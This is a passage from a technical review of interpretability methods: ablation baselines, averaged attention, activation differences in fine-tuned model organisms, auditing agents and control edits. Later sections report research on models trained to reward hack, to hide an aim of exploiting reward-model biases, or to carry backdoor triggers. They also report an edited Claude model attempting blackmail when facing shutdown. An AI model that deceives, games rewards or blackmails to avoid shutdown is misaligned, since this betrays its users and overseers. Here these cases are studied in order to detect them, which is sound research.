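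Causal scrubbing extends resampling to detailed hypotheses. Suppose a researcher believes that an activation represents only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then its value on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its value on (8, 0, 4). The procedure makes every swap the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and measures the effect on performance. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the model uses. Choosing the reference set this way holds constant exactly what the researcher claims matters, rather than whatever a template's prompts happen to share.

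*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state it never reached in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent.

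No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The best constant is the mean, 10, in the yes-or-no example and 1 or −1 in the squaring example.

For the median component on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from an unsuitable replacement rather than from missing information. The hand-built circuit also compares much better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one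 and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation among its ways of finding circuits.

The best constant depends on the task it is optimised for. A constant fitted to indirect-object sentences can give later layers the information that a name comes next, just as a template average can. Optimal ablation therefore shows the most that a fixed value could contribute on this task. The remaining loss is a better measure than other ablation methods provide of how much the task needs the activity that varies with the prompt.

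### Averaging the attention patterns of BERT

An attention head computes a matrix of weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, then uses those weights to add up vectors, called values, from the different positions. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's weight matrix with its average over many texts, but still computed the values from the prompt. Position 5, for example, always took the same proportions from positions 4, 6 and so on, whatever the prompt.

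They applied this to the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three language models that read a whole text at once instead of generating it word by word. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its activations for six tasks. Performance fell by an average of 8% when they fixed every attention matrix. Fixing half of them caused almost no loss, and a few models improved slightly.

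The paper gives 20% as the largest drop, which understates one result in relative terms. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, RoBERTa's score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, or by about a third. The paper also reports what happened with the heads removed altogether, so that no information moved between positions. This makes it possible to calculate how much of attention's benefit the fixed patterns kept. These are the results for the base version of RoBERTa:

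| Task | Normal attention | Average attention | No attention | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

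The shares are rough, especially for parts of speech and paraphrase, because the published scores have only two decimal places and the benefit is small. Still, the order makes sense. Neighbouring words often help to label a word as a noun or a place name, and about 90% of the average matrices attended mostly to neighbouring words. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires matching particular words across the two, and their positions change from one example to the next. On that task the average score drops by only 12%, but a model without attention already scores 0.66, and fixed patterns add just 0.03.

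The 8% figure therefore measures how much these tasks need attention patterns that vary with the prompt, given a classifier trained to do as well as possible with what remains. It does not estimate how much of the model's computation depends on the input, because the words, the values and every other layer still vary with the prompt even when all the matrices are fixed.

The choice of text for the averages made little difference. Using sentences from the inference task for every task changed RoBERTa's scores by at most 0.01. This suggests that the patterns come more from the model and token positions than from the subject of the text.

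Performance dropped more for better models when their attention was fixed, and it dropped more for all the models on their original training task of filling in hidden words. For the three main models, the average loss on that task rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because the loss rose by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, a model trained on a different task. But ELECTRA started with a much worse loss of 3.51, so it also had less room to get worse. Predicting an exact word may simply need more detail from the prompt than choosing between a few labels.

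### Larger models that generate text

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried averaged attention patterns in generative models, mainly to save computation. They chose the heads whose attention varied least between inputs, fixed them at their average patterns halfway through training, and let the rest of the model keep learning. The table shows the effect on the perplexity of a 124-million-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

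| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Average patterns in 25% of heads, halfway through training | 0.8% |
| Average patterns in 50% of heads, halfway through training | 2.5% |
| The same 50% of heads removed, halfway through training | 3.0% |
| Average patterns in a random 50% of heads, halfway through training | 3.6% |
| Average patterns in 25% of heads, after training | 8.2% |

At one billion parameters, fixing 25% of heads halfway through training worsened performance by only 0.5%. The low figures show that a model can learn to do without varying patterns in some heads. The last row is the most relevant to interpretability because its 8.2% shows how much a finished model relied on those patterns, even in the heads that varied least. In another finished model, Qwen3-4B, fixing 10% of heads without further training lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage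 points, and fixing more heads lowered it further.

Fixed heads can also help with tasks that depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues trained models to look up values in a list of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on lists of 64. A model with some fixed heads scored 54.4%, while the ordinary model and two models with heads removed scored 26–29%. This shows that a head with a constant pattern can contribute to an answer that depends entirely on the prompt, because the vectors it moves differ between prompts. It does not show that fixed patterns can do the lookup alone, since the other heads' patterns could still vary.

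*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* replaced every attention head with averages taken by word instead of by position. For example, the fixed pattern records the average attention from "was" to "October" across a body of text. Starting from the word embeddings alone, the paper used these patterns to predict each common word's average activation at every layer. In GPT-2, after centring, the predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true averages through the middle layers. This does not show that the method can predict the activation on any one prompt, because only averages were compared.

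The paper also tested the substitution at different stages of training in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, using the averages made no difference to how well the models predicted real text. A performance gap appeared at about the time the models learned induction, which is the ability to recognize a sequence from earlier in the prompt and continue it the same way. The gap then widened. The heads that departed most from their averages included some that earlier research had linked to learning from examples in the prompt.

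Together with the BERT results, this suggests that fixed patterns are good enough for tasks that depend on which words are present and what usually surrounds them, but much less adequate when the model has to relate particular parts of a prompt to each other. A generative model does more of this as it improves, so the small losses in BERT are a poor guide to how much of a current model's attention an average could replace.

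### One linear map for a whole relation

An average can also replace a larger part of the computation if the reference set is narrow enough. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and the instrument they play. Let s be the activation at the musician's name in some middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model produces the instrument. They approximated all the layers in between with

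o ≈ β · W · s + b

Here W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over about eight examples of the relation. The vector b is the average of the remainder, o − (∂o/∂s) · s, and β is a scaling factor that corrects for W underestimating how much o changes with s. The fitted map is the same for every musician, so if it works on a new name, the difference in the answer must come from s.

They tested 47 relations, counting a success when the map's top word matched the model's own answer. For 48% of the relations, the map matched GPT-J's answer on more than 60% of new subjects. It did worst on some relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For company CEOs, it matched less than 6% of the time, although GPT-J answered many of these correctly.

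The J-lens also uses an averaged Jacobian, but it averages over general text, where the step from musician to instrument would mostly cancel out. Averaging over examples of one relation keeps that step, for the same reason that averaging over one template keeps its grammar. The successes show that, for some relations, the later layers apply much the same operation to every subject. They don't cover the earlier layers, which may have retrieved the instrument before the map begins. The failures show that a model can answer correctly for a relation without using one fixed linear step to do so.

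### Exact maps for single prompts

A map that is exact for one prompt is the opposite extreme from an average. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed how to compute such a map for several families of open models, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden) refined the method. The resulting matrices, one for each token in the prompt, reproduce the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

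The method works because many of a model's non-linear steps multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. One common step multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If the researcher freezes the factor at 0.88, the step becomes an ordinary multiplication and still gives exactly 1.76. Golden freezes the attention weights and the normalisation in the same way, so the whole network becomes a set of matrix multiplications. An ordinary Jacobian would not reproduce the output, because it also includes the effect of x on the factor. At x = 2, the Jacobian is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18.

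The frozen factor is wrong for other values of x. At x = −2, the correct factor is 0.12 and the output is −0.24, but the frozen factor gives −1.76. Golden's matrices also hold only for the prompt on which they were computed, and a small change to the input can produce very different ones. Their accuracy on that prompt is no evidence that the model performs a fixed linear computation, because for any non-zero input and any output, some matrix turns the one into the other. Golden's matrices are informative because they come from the model's own operations, frozen at the values they took on that prompt.

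Golden also applied matrices computed for one prompt to other prompts. The matrices came from a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge". Golden multiplied a new prompt's embeddings by these matrices and mixed the result with that prompt's own activation. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Given a sentence about visiting New York, Gemma 3 12B described a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

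A matrix that represents the relation between a landmark and its city should give a new answer for a new landmark. These matrices still gave the old answer, because the factors frozen into them already depended on the words "Golden Gate". The published examples are a pilot with one steering phrase and three models. Repeating them with matrices from many other phrases would show how reliably a matrix fitted to one prompt imposes that prompt's content on another.

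## What can be read from unrelated text in a fine-tuned model

Researchers studying what a model represents about one prompt usually try to remove whatever is the same on every prompt. But that constant part can be the most useful to an auditor who wants to know how someone has altered the model. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, can shift activations in much the same direction on almost any text, and that direction can reveal what the dataset was about.

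Suppose the activations in the earlier toy example have a third number, for cake, which is 0 on both prompts. The spider prompt has activation (10, 3, 0) and the piano prompt has (10, −3, 0). Fine-tuning on cake recipes raises the third number to 4 on every prompt. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's own average, (10, 0, 4), from its spider activation, (10, 3, 4), leaves (0, 3, 0), which removes the cake number along with everything else the prompts share. Subtracting the original model's activation on the same prompt instead leaves (0, 0, 4), the change made by fine-tuning.

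### Reading the difference between two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the second kind of subtraction. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and calculated

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged δ over the samples, separately for each position.

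They did this for 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw or oddity. The organisms came from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F.
- 6 had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them misbehave more broadly.
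- 6 played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word.
- 1 had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

The researchers used the logit lens and a second tool, Patchscope, to translate the average difference into tokens. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man", ending in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector being studied, and the model tends to continue with a word related to that vector. A language model then judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's tokens were relevant, depending on the organism and model. Choosing the best position raises the score, but the average activations of either model alone scored much lower on the same measure.

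In the steering test, they added the average difference to every position while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday requests, making it as strong as they could without the text becoming incoherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead. Steered answers were generally much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. (The researchers left the cat organism out of this comparison because its training data was only numbers.)

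### The auditing agent

Minder and colleagues then gave the word lists and steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. It could also question the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of times. Other agents could only question the models, without the word lists or steered answers. A separate language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally required the rough topic, and a 4 required some specifics. The table includes a repeat with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason at length before answering.

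| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5, prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with activation differences | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat, prompting only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The paper reports that the GPT-5 agent given activation differences did more than twice as well as the prompting-only agent on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is fragile because the prompting-only agent scored only about 1% on details, so a few more successes would have cut the ratio sharply. With GPT-5 Chat, the advantage was tenfold on details and eightfold on the broad objective. The finding that activation differences help a great deal doesn't depend on either ratio.

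The method also worked when the researchers compared an organism with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. The difference between the two models then includes everything learned in chat training, but the agent did about equally well across five false facts and two models. An auditor may therefore not need the organism's immediate predecessor.

### Why the shift appears and how to weaken it

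Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is why a model's fine-tuning topic can be read from unrelated text. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other text.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text. In the fine-tuned model's activations, they replaced the component along the average difference with the original model's component. In the toy example, this changes (10, 3, 4) back to (10, 3, 0). The replacement made all three fine-tuned models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two of them improved, as expected under the overfitting account. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but no more so than after similar edits along control directions. These directions were differences between pairs of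 real activations, a harder baseline than random vectors.

If sameness in the training data causes the shift, adding unrelated text should weaken it. The researchers mixed web text into the 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding a tenth as much web text as false-fact text substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text, the steered answers were close to the unsteered baseline. But mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. For the bad-advice organisms, mixing in ordinary chats weakened the traces without removing the misbehaviour.

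Other changes were less useful. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the false belief. Blocking the shift's directions during fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly. Training all the weights instead of a small set of added weights made the trace slightly stronger.

Comparisons of base models with their ordinary chat versions showed little or no such trace. Models adapted to food, biomedical or satellite images had a weak trace, which in some cases was still enough for the agent to describe the training. The strong result therefore seems specific to narrow training.

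### What this means for model organisms

Researchers use model organisms to test whether interpretability tools can find hidden flaws. If narrow training makes a model represent its training topic even on unrelated text, a tool can pass the test by detecting the topic. The same tool might fail to find a flaw that arose gradually during broad training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether a trained quirk can be detected. They gave small models one of three quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways, adjusted so that nearly all the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with steering, the logit lens, the J-lens and activation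 oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

In most groups of models with the same quirk, some models were substantially easier to read than others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into the data for a normal stage of training, and generally much harder to detect when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Beyond these patterns, no training method made detection consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and models. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the size of these differences may not carry over to larger ones. But a tool's success on one model is weak evidence that it would find the same behaviour in a model trained differently.

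### "Fake" and "secretly" at the start of a coding reply

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to two model organisms. One was first trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing it properly). It then learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats but not on agentic coding tasks.

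Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted deception-related words among the top ten lens words at that word. For a request to write a credit-card number validator, the readout included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The baseline, which had not been trained on the documents or undergone the coding reinforcement learning, showed "code", "request" and "prompt". It showed essentially no deception-related words across all 40 prompts.

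Since both models received the same prompts, the words must come from the extra training. Gurnee and colleagues interpret them as a representation of deceptive intent as the model begins its reply. But several details suggest something less closely tied to the reply:

- Half of the prompts asked for code without mentioning any test that the model could cheat on, and the words appeared strongly on those too.
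- The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to hack.
- The signal was strongest at the "I" that the researchers had supplied, and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies.

However, the words did not appear on non-coding prompts, so the shift is not constant across all prompts. It most likely accompanies coding requests in general, in which case it would give little information about any particular request for code.

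The second organism comes closer to a fully constant shift. Training taught it that the reward models used to train chatbots have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and that it should exploit them while hiding this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". They were somewhat more common on prompts related to one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Neither word appeared in a baseline without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the organism.

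Nanda was very impressed that the lens could reveal such unexpected words, since researchers had worked hard to discover this aim. He was less sure that the result would generalise to real models, because training a model organism may make it represent its narrow domain all the time. He was not particularly impressed by the coding result, because he suspected that this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect.

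### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Four comparisons would help to determine what a word like "fake" describes in a fine-tuned model.

| Keep the same | Change | If the reading changes too, it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Original or fine-tuned model | The fine-tuning |
| Model | Coding or unrelated prompts | The type of prompt |
| Model and prompt | Replies that cheat or replies that don't | What the model does in that reply |
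| Prompt and the subject of the training data | Training with or without the flaw | The flaw, beyond exposure to its subject |

Gurnee and colleagues report the first two for the coding organism. The third would require sampling many replies to the same prompt and comparing readings from the honest replies with readings from the dishonest ones. The readings would have to be taken after the replies diverge, because the activations at a supplied "I" are identical every time. The fourth would require a model trained on similar documents about reward hacking without becoming disposed to hack. If "fake" and "secretly" were just as common in that model's readings, they would reflect the subject of its training.

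Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a control of the fourth kind to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like backdoor detections in comparison with the original model turned out not to be. In one, a method that searches the weights for the trigger ranked it near the top, but ranked it just as high in the control, where the trigger did nothing. The method had found a phrase the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily a backdoor.

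### Auditing a model and monitoring its replies

A constant shift makes auditing easier because the auditor does not need to know the flaw or find a prompt that provokes it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses only neutral prompts for this reason. If a description of the activations includes a secret word that the prompts never hint at, the word must have come from the model.

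Because the shift also appears on unrelated text, it is useless for determining when the model is acting on its flaw. Suppose 10 of the model's 100 replies exploit a reward-model bias, and "reward" appears in the readout before every reply. Flagging every reply preceded by that word catches all 10, but also the 90 harmless ones, so 10% of the flagged replies are bad, the same as in a random sample. Yet if "reward" never appears in the unmodified model's readout, one reading is enough to tell the two models apart.

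A constant shift can still help cause a flaw that appears only sometimes. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding one fixed steering vector on every prompt. Adding such a vector unconditionally was enough even for a backdoor task, which seems to require different behavior when the trigger is present.

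A threshold in a later layer could explain how fine-tuning can change the model's activations on every prompt but cause the bad behaviour only when the trigger is present. Suppose the layer produces the behaviour only when some quantity exceeds 5. The trigger contributes 4, and fine-tuning adds 3 on every prompt. The total is 7 with the trigger and 3 without it, so only the prompt with the trigger produces the behaviour. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models is 3 in both cases. An auditor who measured only that difference would find a real cause of the flaw but could not tell which prompt produced the behaviour.

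A reading can identify individual cases only if it varies with the model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests this by measuring how well the J-lens probabilities of evaluation-related words separate cases where an organism shows a behaviour from cases where it does not. Perfect separation scores 1, while a shift that is the same in every case would score 0.5, however strong it was.

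## Do edits along a chosen direction do more than random edits?

Researchers test whether a reading affects a model's behaviour by editing the activation along the corresponding direction and checking whether the output changes. But a changed output doesn't by itself show that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with.

Any large enough push disrupts a model, and a push towards a word tends to make the model say that word. Suppose w is a word's row in the unembedding matrix. Adding αw to the final vector h changes the word's score, before normalisation, to

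w · (h + αw) = w · h + α‖w‖²

The increase, α‖w‖², is the same on every prompt. In the earlier toy example, "spider" has the direction (0.5, 1), whose squared length is 1.25. Adding four times this vector to the piano prompt's activation raises "spider" from 2 to 7 and lowers "piano" from 8 to 5. These changes would happen whether or not the model ever used the direction to represent spiders.

### What each control rules out

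A control edit is more informative the more it has in common with the chosen edit.

| Control edit | What it shares with the chosen edit | Explanation it rules out if the chosen edit does more |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Size | Any push this large would do |
| Vector matched to the covariance of real activations | Size, and the directions in which activations normally vary | Any push along well-used directions would do |
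| The whole set of vectors under one random rotation | Lengths, and the angles between vectors | Any set of vectors with this shape would do |
| Random features or heads, matched by layer and number | Where the edit happens and how many parts it changes | Any edit to this many parts of these layers would do |
| Vector for another concept | Size, and the method that produced the vector | Any vector from this method would do |

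The work on SAE errors showed that equal-length random vectors are a weak control. Besides covariance-matched vectors, Lee and Heimersheim proposed using the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of feature vectors, so is their difference, and this control pushes the model along an arbitrary combination of features it uses.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to pushes towards activations the model generated than to pushes in random directions. Artificial activations built from SAE features came closer to real ones when they copied the features' statistics and geometry, but they still lacked the plateau around a real activation, where small pushes barely change the output. Comparing edits at only one size can mislead, because even a meaningful edit may do nothing inside a plateau, while almost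 any edit may change the output far outside it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example of the other-concept control. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as France, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" lens vector in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the edit suppresses the word. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was asked for a different one.

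The model seems to have been using the early representation to avoid the answer. Editing against that representation made the model say the word more often, so suppression of the word cannot explain the result. General disruption is also a poor explanation, because an equally large edit against another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect.

### Labelled features against matched features

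Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, matched their control by layer and number. They studied Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that breaks the computation inside layers into features. They ran a few related prompts, recorded where each feature was active, and used fixed rules to group the features under labels such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

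To test the labels, they tried to swap one entity for another. For example, they suppressed the features for one US state, city and capital and amplified those for another. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. They compared the labelled features with two controls:

- The random control had the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups.
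- The influence control used the features with the most influence on the output, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled features.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
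| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features had more chances to succeed, because their rates count the best of seven combinations for each pair, compared with the best of three random sets. This makes little difference for the capitals, since seven random tries instead of three could raise the random success rate from 0.7% to at most about 1.6%.

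A bigger weakness is that some of the labelled groups directly promote the answer. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" may make the model output "Austin" without changing which state it represents, and neither control rules this out. Birardi and Paulo ran swaps that edited only the intermediate concept, but the rates above combine them with swaps that edited the answer. The results show that the labels predict the features' effects much better than chance, but they are weaker evidence that the model derived the new answer from the new state.

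### Rotated lens vectors and random attention heads

Gurnee and colleagues used a rotation to test whether certain attention heads specialise in copying J-lens content from one position to another. They scored each head on how strongly it amplifies a set of vectors compared with random directions. They also scored whether it keeps the vectors distinct, so that its output for "spider" is more similar to the "spider" vector than to the others.

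The researchers then applied a single random rotation to all the lens vectors, so the vectors no longer pointed in the directions the lens had assigned to words. They picked the top-scoring 1% of heads separately for the real and rotated vectors, so both sets had the same chance of matching some heads well by luck. The best heads for the real vectors still scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. SAE features that were poorly aligned with the lens vectors also had no comparable heads.

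Gurnee and colleagues tested what these "broadcast heads" do by setting the heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the broadcast set.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
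| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

Removing random heads displaced 14% of the words in the word lists, and removing the broadcast heads displaced 33%, so more than two-fifths of the broadcast heads' effect could come from losing that many heads in those layers. An effect on the lens readout is also expected, because the broadcast heads were chosen for copying lens vectors. The injected-concept result is more informative because it measures what the model writes, and removing random heads caused no loss there. However, the control matches heads by layer and number but not by how much they normally add to the residual stream. Zeroing heads with large outputs could be more disruptive regardless of the direction of those outputs.

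### The evaluation-awareness ablation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared its most striking edit only with the unedited model, not with a matched control of this kind. The edit removed the lens directions for 28 tokens such as "fake". Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant about to be shut down, attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses with the edit and in none without it.

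All 13 blackmail attempts came from the edited half of the 360 responses, which would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times if the responses were independent. But removing 28 other directions might also have produced some blackmail, by making the model's reasoning less careful. A suitable control would make edits of the same size, using 28 lens vectors that were active on these prompts but correspond to other words, such as words about offices and email.

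The paper does use such controls elsewhere. Removing J-space content made Claude describe its experiences in flatter language, while equally large edits along other directions at the same layers and positions left the descriptions near their usual level. Some of these other directions came from activations on unrelated text.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which reduced its dishonesty score on one benchmark from 0.25 to 0.07. They then removed 176 ethics-related lens vectors from both the trained model and the original. The trained model's score rose to 0.22 and the original's stayed at 0.25, so that edit does not make models dishonest in general. On a second benchmark, a similar edit raised the trained model's deception score by 0.18 and the original's by 0.10, so much of that effect may be unrelated to the training.

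Even a matched set of directions would not address Nanda's objection that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test". Nanda suspects that deleting those words from the model's output vocabulary would also have greatly reduced talk of testing. Deleting them would be a good control because it would block the words without editing the activations.

Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even when it did not mention a test. It called the scenario a test in 71% of its 180 responses, which leaves about 52 that did not. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the edited model's rate of 7%, those 52 responses should have included about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This is only suggestive, because those responses may have come mostly from prompts that were less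 likely to lead to blackmail anyway.

### Injected thoughts

In injected-thought experiments, the researcher adds a concept vector to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. A "yes" is weak evidence that it does, because a disturbed model may say "yes" more often whatever the question. Godet raised this concern in 2025 about studies of small models that measured shifts in the probability of "yes". Trials without an injection do not address this concern, because nothing disturbs the model. Better controls would be to inject a random vector, or to ask the disturbed model an unrelated question whose answer is "no".

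Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a stricter test. The model had to say that it detected an injected thought before its own text revealed the concept, name the right concept, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all these conditions in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A general tendency to say "yes" cannot explain why the models named the right concepts.

An independent researcher tried to reproduce this on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and got no successes in 400 trials, and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. With weaker injections, the model wrote normally but did not mention the concept, while stronger ones made it name the concept but produce nonsense, such as repeating "caps" over and over when the concept was writing in capitals. Naming the concept is poor evidence of detection when the injection also makes the model repeat it uncontrollably.

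The failure is weaker evidence than 400 trials suggest. The trials covered only two concepts, with just 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. All 20 trials at the best setting would fail about 1% of the time if the true success rate were 20%, and 36% of the time if it were 5%. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have affected the result. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying what it was. A model that did this would fail Lindsey's test.

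Gurnee and colleagues avoided the yes-or-no question by starting Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant", so a correct report of an injected "elephant" would be little evidence that Claude had detected it. The word was also prominent in the lens readout earlier in the prompt, at the comma after "If so", which suggested that Claude might base its answer on the lens content there.

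They then injected lens vectors for 100 concepts into the user's message, one at a time, and the model named the right concept in most trials. The concepts serve as controls for each other, because a general disturbance would not make the model name "lightning" for one vector and a different correct word for another. The "lightning" injection did not make the model write "lightning" earlier in the reply.

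However, a lens vector is a direction constructed to make a word more likely later on, and the end of the reply may be the only place where a noun like "lightning" fits. The injection might have the same effect on a question unrelated to detecting thoughts, such as a request for a random noun. If it did, the result would show that the vector makes a word available to the model, but not that the model was observing its own state.

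### Can a subspace edit activate an unused pathway?

The controls so far compare a chosen direction with others. An edit can pass them all and still work in a way that the model never does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this problem for subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from one prompt to another. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

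h_patched = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] · v

Researchers often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that the patch produces the desired output.

The problem appears in a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but this value is always zero. For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

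Patching the third value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, by the route the network normally uses. Patching along an equal mix of the first two values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which has no effect on the output, and writes part of it into the second value, which is normally unused. The output changes as it should, although neither value normally carries x to the output.

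Makelov and colleagues reported a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Using DAS, they identified a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that earlier analysis had found to contribute almost nothing. They argue that such directions are likely to exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of a model that communicate a feature, and that it is implausible for all those layers to represent the feature. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, so they do not reject DAS altogether.

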